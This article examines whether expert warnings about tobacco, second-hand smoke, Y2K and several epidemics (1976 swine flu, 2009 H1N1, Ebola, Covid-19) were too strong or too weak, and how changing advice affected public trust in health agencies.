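Researchers have modelled how many lives tobacco control saved and how many more it could have saved, but their models do not directly estimate the harm caused by a late warning. Theodore Holford of Yale and colleagues projected American smoking patterns up to 1964 forward as though no campaign had followed, then compared the result with actual deaths. They estimated that tobacco control had prevented 8 million early deaths by 2012, a figure Scientific American also reports. Medical Xpress (2014) reports a gain of 157 million years of life. Smoking still killed almost 18 million Americans in the same period.

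Six groups of modellers estimated that about 2.5 million fewer Americans would have died of lung cancer between 1975 and 2000 if every smoker had quit in 1965 and nobody had started again. Actual changes in smoking prevented about 800,000 of those deaths, or roughly a third. No warning could have made everyone quit at once, so not all of the other 1.7 million deaths can be blamed on delay.

Patents for removing nicotine from tobacco date from the 1920s and 1930s. *The Public Health Gains Had Cigarette Companies Chosen to Sell Very Low Nicotine Cigarettes* (Levy, Cummings and colleagues, 2021) projects that switching entirely to cigarettes too weak to sustain addiction would have prevented 21 million American deaths over a century if the companies had done it in 1965, and 16.3 million if they had waited until 1985. No country has made such a switch, and the size of the projected effect rests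 on estimates from a panel of experts. Based on the panel's middle estimates, the modellers assumed that half as many people would start smoking.

A rough calculation suggests that an American report in 1957 might have prevented about 2.4 million more deaths by 2014. It supposes that the number of deaths prevented each year rose steadily from zero in 1964 and added up to 8 million over 50 years. Starting seven years earlier would multiply that total by (57 ÷ 50)², or 1.3. The calculation also assumes that people in 1957 would have responded as they did in 1964, which is generous. Some smokers had already changed their habits in the 1950s, and 41% of Americans told Gallup in January 1954 that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. If an earlier report had achieved only a tenth of the estimated benefit, it would still have prevented about 240,000 deaths.

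### The EPA and second-hand smoke

By the 1980s researchers were studying people who breathed other people's smoke. In January 1993 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classified second-hand smoke as a known human carcinogen after reviewing more than 30 studies, mostly of non-smokers married to smokers. The agency estimated that it caused about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American non-smokers.

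The effect was much smaller than that of smoking, and therefore harder to establish. When the EPA combined 11 American studies, it found that the exposed non-smokers had 1.19 times the usual risk. It also gave a confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. Scientists usually report a 95% interval, but the EPA had changed to the narrower 90% interval, which ran from 1.04 to 1.35. (A value of 1 would mean no effect.)

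The agency argued that smoke already known to cause cancer in smokers was very unlikely to protect anyone else, so it needed to test for an effect in only one direction. The argument is reasonable, but changing the standard partway through an assessment invites suspicion. The change mattered less than critics implied, because a 95% interval calculated from the published one would have started at about 1.01 or 1.02, still just above 1.

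The tobacco companies sued, and in July 1998 Judge William Osteen ruled for them. He found that the EPA had violated the law under which it did the assessment, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Flue-Cured Tobacco Coop. Stabilization Corp. v. EPA* (1998). He also said the agency had "made findings based on selective information", a passage quoted in Media Awareness Project's *EPA Overstated Cancer Link To Secondhand Smoke*. Many independent scientists had already criticised the statistics in 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Faults EPA Findings on Secondhand Smoke Impact*.

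In December 2002 an appeals court threw out Osteen's ruling. The judges held that a court could not review the report because it was not a "final agency action", according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative Stabilization Corp. v. EPA*. They did not decide whether the EPA's science was sound, so neither side can use their decision as evidence about the risk.

Later research settled most of the argument in the EPA's favour. In 2006 the Surgeon General concluded that living with a smoker raises a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 20% to 30%, slightly more than the EPA had estimated. The warning did well on the outcome test, but on the evidence test, the EPA expressed more confidence in 1993 than the American studies alone could justify. The chemistry of the smoke and its known effects on smokers did give the warning good independent support.

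Some of the exaggeration came from news coverage. California Healthline's *Secondhand Smoke* said the EPA had found second-hand smoke "as hazardous as radon", a natural radioactive gas. The two were in the same category, but that category describes only how strong the evidence is. At the time, the EPA estimated that radon caused about 14,000 deaths a year.

### The heart attacks that vanished in Helena

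The claims about smoking bans and heart attacks were further from the truth. In 2002 the small city of Helena, Montana, banned smoking in public places and workplaces, but opponents had the ban suspended after six months. Two local doctors and Stanton Glantz, a Californian researcher and prominent anti-smoking campaigner, counted heart attack admissions at the city's hospital. They reported in the *British Medical Journal* in 2004 that there were 24 among local people during the ban, compared with an average of 40 in the same months of other years.

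Heart attack admissions fell by 40%, but the confidence interval for the reduction ran from 0.3 to 31.7 admissions, or from almost nothing to about 80%. The researchers wrote cautiously that smoke-free laws "may be associated" with less heart disease. Many campaigners and journalists repeated only the 40% figure. Later studies of Pueblo, Colorado, and Bowling Green, Ohio, found falls of 27% and 39%.

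A simple calculation should have made people doubt the number. Researchers estimate that regular exposure to second-hand smoke raises the risk of heart disease by about 30%. If every heart attack patient in a town were an exposed non-smoker, and a ban ended all their exposure, admissions would fall by 0.3 ÷ 1.3, or 23%. A real ban has a much smaller effect because people still smoke at home, though it may also persuade some smokers to quit.

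Larger studies found much smaller effects. After England banned smoking in enclosed public places in 2007, emergency heart attack admissions fell by 2.4% more than the existing trend predicted. Many English workplaces were already smoke-free, so a ban might do more elsewhere. But in 2011 Kanaka Shetty and colleagues used nationwide American data and found no statistically significant fall in heart attacks after bans. When they drew many small samples from their data to imitate the town studies, large rises were as common as large falls, but a town with a large rise probably would not have prompted a paper.

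The early results, at least as campaigners used them, therefore exaggerated the danger of second-hand smoke. In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded that bans do reduce heart attacks but declined to say by how much. The case for a ban never depended on a 40% drop, because even England's 2.4% drop meant about 1,200 fewer emergency admissions in the first year.

### Who lost credibility

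The industry's own files did it the most damage. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive. That year an anonymous source sent Glantz thousands of pages from one of those companies, Brown & Williamson, including a 1963 memo with the words "nicotine is addictive". Lawsuits by American states then forced the companies to release millions more pages.

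In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the main tobacco companies had broken federal racketeering law by conspiring for decades to deceive the public. An appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009. From 2017 the companies had to publish statements that smoking kills an average of 1,200 Americans a day.

Health bodies came out of the dispute well. By 1999, 92% of Americans accepted that smoking was a cause of lung cancer. People can believe one warning without trusting the next, though, and by then they had also had 45 years to see smokers die.

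The overestimates did not stop governments from acting. Hundreds of American communities had based smoking rules on the EPA's report before Osteen's ruling, and New York, Ireland and England all passed broad bans after it. Britain's Royal College of Physicians credits its estimate of deaths from passive smoking with changing the debate in Parliament. The overestimates may still have led some people to distrust health advice, but pollsters rarely ask about a single claim, so nobody can say how many.

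The errors probably did their main lasting harm by giving opponents material for attacks. In 1993 Philip Morris and its public relations advisers helped set up the Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which presented itself as an independent group and attacked the EPA's assessment as "junk science". It later used the same phrase against climate research.

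## Why it is hard to tell whether the Y2K warning was too high

Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing their computers for Y2K, and 1 January 2000 passed quietly. People still disagree about whether the repairs averted a disaster or no disaster was coming. With smoking, tobacco companies could dispute what caused lung cancer, but not that people were dying of it.

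### The fault

Programmers began writing years as two digits when memory was expensive and a punched card held only 80 characters. In an example from Bowen (2015), a computer in 1995 could calculate the age of someone born in 1970 as 95 − 70 = 25. In 2000 it would get 00 − 70 = −70, and might stop with an error or continue with the wrong age. Programs that check expiry dates, sort records or calculate interest could fail in the same way.

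*What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017), by a software engineer who ran Y2K consulting for the accountancy firm Deloitte, describes several related faults. Many PCs would reset their clocks to 1 April 1980. Some programmers had used the year 99 to mark the last record in a file, and others had forgotten that 2000 was a leap year.

A few failures happened before 2000. In 1992 a 104-year-old American woman, born in "88", received an invitation to join a class of four-year-olds. Engineers found more serious faults by testing. When a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, the computers could not recognise the date and shut the reactor down. Britain's Ministry of Defence discovered that its Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired. The fault was clearly real, but it is much harder to say what it would have done to a whole country.

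### Who predicted what

Engineers mostly gave a range of outcomes. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, recorded the estimates he had given his university in July 1998, which he considered fairly typical of engineers working on the problem:

| Chance | What would happen in Britain |
|---|---|
| 5% | Serious national disruption, such as power cuts of more than 48 hours |
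| 15% | Lesser but significant disruption, such as failures of some local utilities |
| 60% | Disruption caused indirectly by business failures overseas |
| 20% | No measurable damage to the economy |

The last line came closest to what happened. Anderson had thought that outcome quite possible, so a quiet New Year did not discredit him. He had also taken the worst case seriously, and in 1996 he bought a secluded house with a wood stove and a well, partly in case the bug caused chaos. By December 1999 the well had broken and he hadn't got round to fixing it.

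Consultants made bolder forecasts. Gartner, a research firm that also sold advice on Y2K, told Congress that 30% of all computer applications would not be ready in time, according to gihyo.jp's *Pacific Connection*. Its rival Forrester predicted serious failures in critical systems at 300 of the world's largest corporations, according to Archives of IT.

Governments grew calmer as the date approached. In June 1998 Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the US Senate's special Y2K committee, said he didn't know whether to expect a "bump in the road" or a worldwide recession (quoted in FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*, 1999). By early 1999 his committee was calling talk of the death of civilisation "greatly exaggerated" but the problem "very real", according to Baptist Press' *Y2K 'very real,' more effort needed to avert disruptions* (1999). In November *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the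 United States*, by the US Commerce Department economists Brown and Campbell (1999), forecast no more than a temporary effect on growth, which was about right.

Popular prophets expected "the end of the world as we know it", often shortened online to TEOTWAWKI, and they over-warned by any standard. A few sceptics, including the Australian economist John Quiggin (*The Y2K scare*, 2004), expected almost nothing to happen. Others in the debate called these sceptics "Pollyannas".

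Many people heard more from those predicting disaster than from the engineers. Anderson's warnings of 1997 and 1998 got massive coverage, but journalists found his later reassurance boring. Umpleby (2001), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, reports that the press answered "Good news is no news" when people asked why it hadn't publicised the progress of repairs.

### What it cost

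Gartner made the best-known forecast, that repairs would cost between $300 billion and $600 billion worldwide. Washington Technology's *Is the Price Right?* (1996) traces the upper figure to Gartner's assumption that organisations would check and rewrite all 575 billion lines of code then in service, at $1.10 a line, or a little over $600 billion. An analyst at a rival firm, Input, objected that about 80% of date routines play no part in calculations and could be left alone. That would cut the bill to about $120 billion, and Input's own estimate was $56 billion. Gartner replied that somebody would still have to look at all the code to find the routines that mattered.

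Estimates made near or after the date were no more consistent. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), its closing report, collected these:

| Who made the estimate | Worldwide | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A *Newsweek* journalist | $500 billion | |
| International Data Corporation | $320 billion | $134 billion |
| Gartner | | $150–225 billion |
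| US Commerce Department | | About $100 billion |

Most estimates of Y2K spending are consistent with Gartner's original range, but that is poor evidence that the danger was as large as Gartner thought. Managers who had read cost forecasts may have budgeted to match them. Some of the money also paid for new computers that organisations would soon have bought anyway. Thomas puts the world total at $300 billion to $500 billion but admits that the evidence is weak.

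### Two unknowns and one observation

The quiet New Year is hard to interpret because people can see only the harm that got past the precautions:

observed harm = unprevented harm × (1 − share prevented)

Suppose the observed harm was 2 units. The threat may have been 2 and the repairs useless, since 2 × (1 − 0) = 2, or the threat may have been 200 and the repairs 99% effective, since 200 × (1 − 0.99) = 2. This is the prevention paradox, which also arises when precautions keep an epidemic small. A useless precaution against a small threat can leave the same evidence as a successful one against a large threat. Defenders of the repairs can therefore claim to have averted a disaster of any size, and the observed harm alone is not enough to prove them wrong.

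An obvious solution is to look at places that took few precautions. But computer companies sent corrected software to customers all over the world, so even a country that did nothing had some protection. If those updates prevented a share g of the harm everywhere, and a country's own repairs prevented a share r of what was left, then

observed harm = unprevented harm × (1 − g) × (1 − r)

Suppose a prepared country suffers 2 units of harm from Y2K and a similar unprepared one suffers 4, after both received software updates from their suppliers. The prepared country's own repairs prevented half of the harm that remained after the updates. But the original threat could have been 4 units if the updates were useless, or 200 if they prevented 98% of the harm. A finance minister deciding whether to pay for a national repair programme mainly needs to know what share of the remaining harm it would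 prevent, which the comparison provides. Anyone judging the people who raised the alarm needs to know the size of the original threat, because the alarm also led suppliers to write the updates.

Testing avoids the problem, because a tester who sets a clock forward sees the failure before anyone has fixed its cause. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that only 83 used dates. About three of those had faults, each of which could have stopped a production process.

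### The places that did little

Italy was the sceptics' favourite example. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and a British business group advised travellers to avoid the country for five weeks around New Year. Very little went wrong, although the Senate committee's list of reported faults includes failures at courthouses in Naples and Venice and the loss of 1999 data at a court in Bari.

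Umpleby's explanation is that multinational companies had been working with Italian utilities and suppliers long before the government took an interest. When the national coordinator began calling the utilities, they told him, "It's been fixed." Umpleby heard this at a conference of Y2K managers, who were not neutral, but Italy's spending supports part of his explanation. Figures that Thomas quotes put it at $2.5 billion in 1999, or about $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. Telephone lines are a crude measure of how many computers a country has. Still, Italy seems to have spent proportionally about half as much as the United States and done about as well. That is better evidence that the United States could have spent half as much than that it could have spent nothing.

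Russia and South Korea had more visible trouble. A boiler pump failure cut off heating to 8,900 people in Russia's far east, and about 900 South Korean families also lost heating. A South Korean court summoned 170 people to appear on 4 January 1900. American and European organisations had helped Russia repair essential equipment, and some Russian power plants ran under manual control. The Senate committee found that most fixes abroad were temporary, with engineers turning clocks back.

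An article in The Conversation argues that software patches protected those who did not prepare. This is plausible for widely sold products. For example, only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that balance loads in power, water and gas networks. But Quiggin points out that people usually justified a huge programme by saying that engineers had to check vast numbers of devices one by one. If suppliers' updates were enough to protect countries that never did this, much of the checking elsewhere was unnecessary.

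Small firms and schools provide the best evidence for another explanation, that people could repair most faults after they appeared. Quiggin calls this policy "fix on failure". Surveys before the date change found that over 70% of American companies had already had Y2K faults, and the public knew about almost none of them. The Senate committee's list includes a report of malfunctions at more than 15% of France's small businesses. Brown and Campbell considered education one of the least prepared sectors, yet the faults reported there were mostly about as serious as payroll errors in Canadian schools. There were certainly more faults than were reported, since firms had no reason to advertise them. Australia, Germany and 30 other countries officially reported none, although news services had found many there.

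Waiting to repair computer systems until they fail works only if somebody notices the failure. From January 2000, a system used by nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them got wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Nobody caught the mistake until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusually high number of babies with Down's syndrome.

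Experts had also overestimated part of the threat. The most frightening predictions concerned embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pipelines and factory machines. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2% to 3% of them to fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 suggested that 0.001% would. A British government report had counted about 7 billion embedded systems worldwide, so the expected number of failures fell from roughly 140 million or more to about 70,000.

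Anderson's survey of Cambridge University's equipment in early 1999 had a similar result. It covered more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, from hospital laboratories to an aerial photography unit. Some systems needed replacing, including door locks and burglar alarms, but he found none that would have caused a catastrophe if staff had ignored it until January 2000. But Cambridge benefited from suppliers' patches for its most expensive machines, so the survey mainly measured what the university's own efforts added.

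Each of the four explanations therefore holds for some systems. Repairs mattered most in large financial and industrial systems, updates in standard products, and quick fixes in small firms. The danger from embedded chips was far smaller than forecasters had said.

### A real fault and a doubtful bill

The Senate committee concluded that the spending was necessary because evidence from 1998 and early 1999 had convinced it that doing nothing was too risky. This is a fair use of the evidence test for decisions made in 1998, but it is less convincing for money spent late in 1999, when chip tests were encouraging and some dates pundits had warned about had passed without trouble.

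Quiggin thinks the evidence was decisive by the middle of 1999. Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur that year. Since nobody reported a critical failure, he argues, the best estimate for 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs. But companies had been repairing systems for years by then, so the lack of critical failures in 1999, like that in 2000, could mean either that the repairs worked or that the risk was always low. Having none in 1999 also doesn't rule out several in 2000. If critical failures occur independently, a year with three expected failures would still have none about one time in twenty. If that year accounted for 35% of the expected total, five or six more would still be expected, and one of them might be a power grid failure.

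His argument about incentives is stronger. A manager who recommended fix on failure would gain little by being right and could be fired or lose a lawsuit by being wrong. A manager who recommended repairing everything was safe either way, because if nothing happened, people could credit the repairs. The prevention paradox therefore encouraged overspending beforehand and also made the warning harder to judge afterwards.

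The cost-loss rule applies to each system separately, and the results varied widely. BP's oil exploration business told its consultants that finding a single error on its platforms had justified its whole Y2K programme. At a government body that mainly produced reports, where Quiggin sat on the board, the recommended precautions included checking the microwave ovens. One Cambridge department used the bug as an excuse to ask for a new microwave. Some suppliers refused to certify equipment that they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would replace it.

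Checking a system for the fault could be worthwhile even if the fault turned out to be absent. One manager quoted in CIO's *Was the Y2K Millennium Bug fear overblown?* thought that about 70% of the concern had proved unfounded, "but you had to do the research anyway" in fields such as finance and health care. This is a much stronger argument for checking a bank's software than for checking an oven.

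Nobody can say what share of the total was wasted, partly because governments hardly tried to find out. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and its 17-page report on the spending included no analysis of costs and benefits. Most of those who have since given an opinion had already taken a side. The Senate committee had urged the repairs, Thomas had sold them, and Quiggin had publicly predicted that little would happen.

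### How people remembered it

Many people soon decided that the Y2K warning had been exaggerated. By 6 January 2000 some were already claiming that consultants had invented the bug, according to *Rankin On Thursday* (Rankin, 2000). In a survey that year of 1,750 computer professionals and consumers, 63% said Y2K had been mostly hype. Quiggin looked at 160 news stories that mentioned Y2K in October 2003, and more than 100 of them referred either to an unfounded scare or to the boom and slump in equipment sales.

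Programmers who had worked through the late 1990s resented this. Peter de Jager, the Canadian whose 1993 article "Doomsday 2000" drew attention to the problem, told Columbia Engineering's oral history that people called them "fear mongers, charlatans, and scam artists". He had never told people to hoard food, and he spent New Year's Eve on a flight to London to show that flying was safe.

John Koskinen, who oversaw the American government's preparations, told Winter in *Separating Hype from Reality* that the only way to be a hero would have been for half the world to stop and then start again. He also thought some of the failures would normally have been big news. American defence officials, for instance, lost the use of an intelligence satellite system, but this looked trivial to people who had been led to expect the end of the world.

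Thomas concedes that people exaggerated the threat, and thinks this was partly a "necessary step" to get attention and speed up repairs. Exaggeration may well have helped in 1997, when many executives were ignoring the problem. But it also gave the public good reason to feel misled in 2000, and engineers who had stated the risk carefully were blamed too.

The sceptics did not gain much either. Quiggin wrote in *Y2K*, 25 years later, that being right had brought him "vindication, but no credit", and that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

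"Y2K" has become shorthand for a false alarm by experts, and critics of warnings about climate change, vaccines and now AI have used it. Quiggin (2009), in *An echo of Y2K*, noted that self-described climate sceptics had mostly gone along with the Y2K consensus until the date passed, then made Y2K a staple of their rhetoric. He thinks most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted, but he rejects the comparison because climate scientists had decades of published research behind them, while almost nobody had published a serious study of Y2K's likely costs.

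None of these accounts measures whether people trusted programmers less afterwards. Programmers' standing inside companies seems to have risen, since the Senate committee found that executives now gave computer systems a higher priority. The damage was clearer for experts in other fields, who had to explain why their warnings were not another Y2K.

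## How changing pandemic estimates and advice affected trust

The Y2K problem could happen only once, but new viruses keep appearing, and the same organisations have to judge each one. In the United States this is mainly the job of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, and internationally it is the job of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency. Both have warned too strongly about some outbreaks and too weakly or too late about others.

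### The swine flu that stayed at Fort Dix

In early February 1976 a sick recruit at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, went on an overnight march and died. The CDC found swine flu in him and three other soldiers. *The Swine Flu Affair*, by the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg, gives four reasons why officials were worried. The soldiers had probably caught the virus from each other, not from pigs. Experts thought a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Nobody under 50 was likely to be immune. The virus's surface proteins were also very different from those of the flu then in circulation, and leading experts assumed that such a change would always bring a pandemic.

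Other evidence was reassuring. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus, but only 13 were known to have fallen ill, including the one who died. Doctors looked for further spread between people in New Jersey, at other army camps and abroad, and found none.

The CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Most of them later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody gave a number at the meeting. The CDC's director, David Sencer, then recommended in a memo to his superiors that the whole country be vaccinated. He wrote that there was a "strong possibility" of a pandemic and that the probability was unknown. This wording was misleading for a chance of 2% to 20%, so Sencer over-warned without giving a wrong figure. He was proud of refusing to give politicians a number, according to *Reflections*, the closing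 chapter of the National Academies' book. President Gerald Ford announced the programme later that month.

Even a small chance of a pandemic could have justified vaccination. *Heading off the next pandemic* puts American deaths in the fairly mild pandemic of 1968–69 at 34,000, and a 2% chance of that many deaths is an expected loss of 680 lives. The vaccine's worst side effect, which officials discovered only later, killed about one in two million people vaccinated. At that rate, vaccinating all 200 million Americans would have killed roughly 100 people. If the vaccine had prevented every flu death, its expected benefit would have been greater than those 100 deaths as long as the chance of such a pandemic was above 0.3%.

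But officials had a better option than vaccinating everyone at once. Russell Alexander, one of the advisers, wanted to make the vaccine and store it until the virus reappeared. Manufacturers had to order eggs within two weeks to grow the vaccine in time, but officials could decide later whether to inject it. Sencer put both decisions in one memo with one deadline. The advisers never discussed what evidence would make them stop, so when the summer passed without any cases, Ford's officials could still tell him that a pandemic was possible.

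Vaccinations began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70 died soon after getting their shots at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended the programme. The CDC then explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people in their early seventies die each day, so some were bound to die soon after a vaccination. Its staff had expected such deaths but had not told the public, partly because they feared fewer people would volunteer.

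More than 40 million Americans had been vaccinated against swine flu by mid-December, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. By then doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that causes paralysis, among vaccinated people. The risk seemed to be eleven times higher after vaccination, at about 1 in 105,000. That rate would mean roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths among 40 million people. The government halted the programme on 16 December. Only one swine flu case that autumn, in Missouri, had no direct link to pigs.

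Some of Sencer's staff had seen the danger to the CDC's credibility in March. One recalled that if no pandemic came, people would accuse the agency of "crying wolf", and that if one did come, they would be angry about shortages. The new health secretary replaced Sencer within weeks of taking office. A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency that journalists saw as above suspicion, and that it had now "lost its innocence". Neustadt and Fineberg had no surveys of public trust to test this. Polls did show fewer people planning to be vaccinated from mid-October on, but the drop followed the Pittsburgh deaths and began before anyone could be sure that no pandemic was coming.

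### A mild pandemic and a late alarm

In June 2009 WHO declared a pandemic of swine flu, a new H1N1 flu. In July Britain's chief medical officer published planning figures of 3,100 to 65,000 British deaths. Officials cut the worst case to 19,000 in September and to 1,000 in October, and in the end 457 people died. People still remembered the 65,000 during Covid-19, when an image attacking Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, listed it as one of his failed predictions. The Ferret's *Neil Ferguson Covid-19 predictions* examined the claim.

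WHO counted about 18,500 laboratory-confirmed deaths worldwide from the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. Researchers later estimated the true number at about 284,000, still far below the million or more deaths in each of the pandemics of 1957 and 1968.

Two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, complained that WHO had changed its definition of a pandemic so that the disease no longer had to be severe, according to the Australian magazine Inside Story. WHO replied that its formal plans had never required severity, although a page on its website had mentioned "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". In 2010 the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe accused health authorities of wasting public money and spreading unjustified fear, and criticised WHO's secrecy about its advisers. In 2011 a committee appointed by WHO found no evidence of wrongdoing, but faulted the secrecy and the lack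 of any measure of severity. Its chairman, Harvey Fineberg, had criticised American officials in 1978 for failing to separate how far a virus might spread from how many people it might kill.

After being criticized for overreacting to swine flu in 2009, WHO reacted too slowly to Ebola. Doctors identified Ebola in Guinea in March 2014, but WHO did not declare an emergency until August, and an independent panel later called the delay unjustifiable. Some public health scholars suspect that the earlier criticism had made WHO's officials more hesitant, though governments' worries about trade and travel are another explanation.

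In September 2014 the CDC projected up to 1.4 million Ebola cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by the following January if no extra help came and people did not change their behavior. The whole West African epidemic came to about 28,600 cases. The CDC's researchers had multiplied reported cases by 2.5 to allow for unreported ones and assumed that rapid growth would continue for four months. They had also calculated that the epidemic would begin to die out once about 70% of patients were receiving care in places where they could not infect others. Liberian families were already changing how they cared for the sick and buried the dead, so the assumption of unchanged behavior was out of date almost immediately, and new cases there began to fall at about the time of publication.

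### From "low risk" to 510,000 deaths

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, health officials erred mostly by being too reassuring. On 14 January 2020 WHO repeated a preliminary Chinese finding of "no clear evidence" that the virus spread between people. Later that month CDC officials called the immediate risk to Americans low, and Anthony Fauci, head of the US government's infectious disease institute, said the virus was not a major threat to the country. At the end of February he said people did not yet need to change their habits, but that this could change.

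Those statements were roughly accurate about the risk of catching Covid-19 on the day they were made, when the United States had few known cases. But if infections double every five days, 100 infections become 6,400 in a month. People who heard that the risk was low would reasonably have thought this applied to the coming weeks too. Nancy Messonnier of the CDC warned on 25 February that disruption to everyday life might be severe, but according to Mother Jones' *A New Analysis Predicts 1.1 Million Coronavirus Deaths*, President Trump spent weeks playing down the threat.

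British officials also underestimated the virus. Crikey, an Australian news site, describes the government's early approach as hands-off. The government's chief scientific adviser suggested that about 60% of the population would need to catch the virus to bring it under control. Planners had assumed that demand for intensive care would be half what doctors in Italy and Britain soon reported.

Those reports helped to change British policy. On 16 March Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, estimated what would happen under different policies. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others, which meant that 81% of people would eventually catch the virus, and that 0.9% of those infected would die. For a population of 65 million, simple multiplication gives about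 470,000 deaths. Their full model, which simulated households, schools and workplaces, gave 510,000. These were their main results for Great Britain:

| Policy | Projected deaths |
|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 |
| Mitigation: isolating the sick, quarantining their households and distancing for the over-70s | About 250,000 |
| Isolation, quarantine and distancing for everyone, as needed over two years | 85,000 to 98,000 |
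| The same, and closing schools and universities | 8,700 to 39,000 |

The ranges depend on how many intensive care patients there are when the government tightens the rules. Ferguson and colleagues called the first scenario unlikely because they expected people to change their behaviour without orders. They also warned that its estimate left out the extra deaths if hospitals were overwhelmed. Britain locked down a week after the report.

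By March 2022, more than 160,000 people in the United Kingdom had died within 28 days of a positive test. That is less than a third of the 510,000 deaths projected for an unmitigated epidemic, but more than any of the projections for the strictest policies. Many critics treated the 510,000 figure as a failed forecast, although it described the one scenario that nobody expected to happen. The comparison between deaths and projections is rough because the projections assumed no vaccine, more infectious variants appeared later, and the government kept changing the rules.

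On 25 March Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that, with restrictions in place, British deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000 and could be much lower. Truth or Fiction (2020), a fact-checking site, examined reports that presented this as a retreat from the earlier figure. But the two estimates assumed different policies. The later one proved too low, as the death toll passed 20,000 within a month. Ferguson partly explains the error in Imperial College London's *Neil Ferguson talks modelling, lockdown and scientific advice with MPs*. His team had assumed that border checks missed two thirds of infected arrivals, when the share was closer to 90%, so the epidemic was further along than they thought. They had also expected care homes to be better protected.

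A better criticism uses countries that never locked down. The Daily Economy's *Imperial College predicted catastrophe in every country on earth*, published by an institute that campaigned against lockdowns, compares the Imperial team's projections with deaths after a year. The team projected 179,000 deaths for Taiwan, which had 12, and far too many for Sweden, South Korea and Japan. These cases are good evidence that a country could avoid the unmitigated outcome without ordering everyone to stay at home. But because Taiwan closed its borders early and traced contacts, and many Swedes stayed at home voluntarily, they are poor evidence of how many people would have died without such responses.

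### The advice on masks

Forecasts are bound to change when new evidence arrives, but the first advice on masks was flawed because officials let a worry about supplies affect what they said about the evidence. On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told people on Twitter to stop buying masks, saying that they were "NOT effective in preventing general public from catching" the virus but that health workers needed them. On 3 April the CDC recommended that everyone wear cloth face coverings where distancing was difficult.

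The change in mask advice was partly a reasonable response to new evidence. Researchers had learned that people without symptoms could spread the virus, which strengthened the case for apparently healthy people to cover their faces. But in June 2020 Fauci acknowledged that officials had also been concerned about a shortage of masks for hospitals.

The need to save masks for doctors and nurses was a good reason to ask the public not to buy them, but it did not justify saying that masks did not work when the evidence was uncertain. Officials could have followed Jeffrey's approach from the debate about values in science by stating how likely masks were to help, and then asked the public to leave them for medical staff. Anyone who noticed the contradiction between saying that masks did not work and saying that medical staff needed them had reason to wonder which other health claims officials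 had adjusted to influence behaviour.

### Telling people that advice will change

*A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes* (Gretton, Meyers and colleagues, 2021) tested whether reminders of changed guidance reduce trust and whether a short explanation beforehand helps. In a first experiment, 300 people in Canada and the United States read four short passages about Covid-19. Half read that guidance had stayed the same, for example that officials had recommended masks for months, and the rest read that it had changed. The second group rated scientists' expertise and trustworthiness about 0.4 points lower on a seven-point scale.

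The second experiment, with 1,399 Americans, added a 98-word message for some participants before they read the passages. It explained that science keeps finding better evidence, and asked them to imagine being an official whose advice had to follow it. Average ratings of public health authorities were:

| Message beforehand | Guidance described as | Expertise | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
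| None | Consistent | 5.30 | 5.17 |
| None | Changed | 4.91 | 4.80 |
| Forewarning | Consistent | 5.01 | 4.98 |
| Forewarning | Changed | 5.09 | 5.08 |

Warning people that the guidance might change removed the penalty for changing it. The warning also prevented a small drop in intention to get vaccinated, although that result was weaker. But it lowered the expertise rating among people who then read that the guidance had stayed the same, so warning about changes that never come may do some harm.

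The experiment has other limits. The message came from researchers, and Gretton and colleagues acknowledge that people might treat the same words from a health official as an excuse. They measured opinions only minutes later. All the changes were towards greater caution, so the results may not apply to an agency that withdraws an alarm. The message would also have misled people about masks, because it attributed changes in advice entirely to better evidence.

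### What the surveys recorded

Gallup has asked Americans for many years whether the CDC is doing an excellent or good job. In Adkins (2026), in *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low*, the series runs from 2003 to September 2026. Selected results are:

| Year | Share rating the CDC excellent or good |
|---|---|
| 2003 | 66% |
| 2009 | 61% |
| 2013 | 60% |
| 2014 | 50% |
| 2019 | 64% |
| 2021 | 40% |
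| 2026 | 26% |

The mild pandemic of 2009 seems to have done the CDC's rating little harm, since the rating was almost the same in 2013. It fell in 2014, after the agency had assured Americans that their hospitals could handle Ebola and two nurses in Dallas then caught the disease from a patient. That failed reassurance is a more likely cause of the fall than the alarming projection for West Africa, although Gallup did not ask people for their reasons. By 2019 the rating had recovered.

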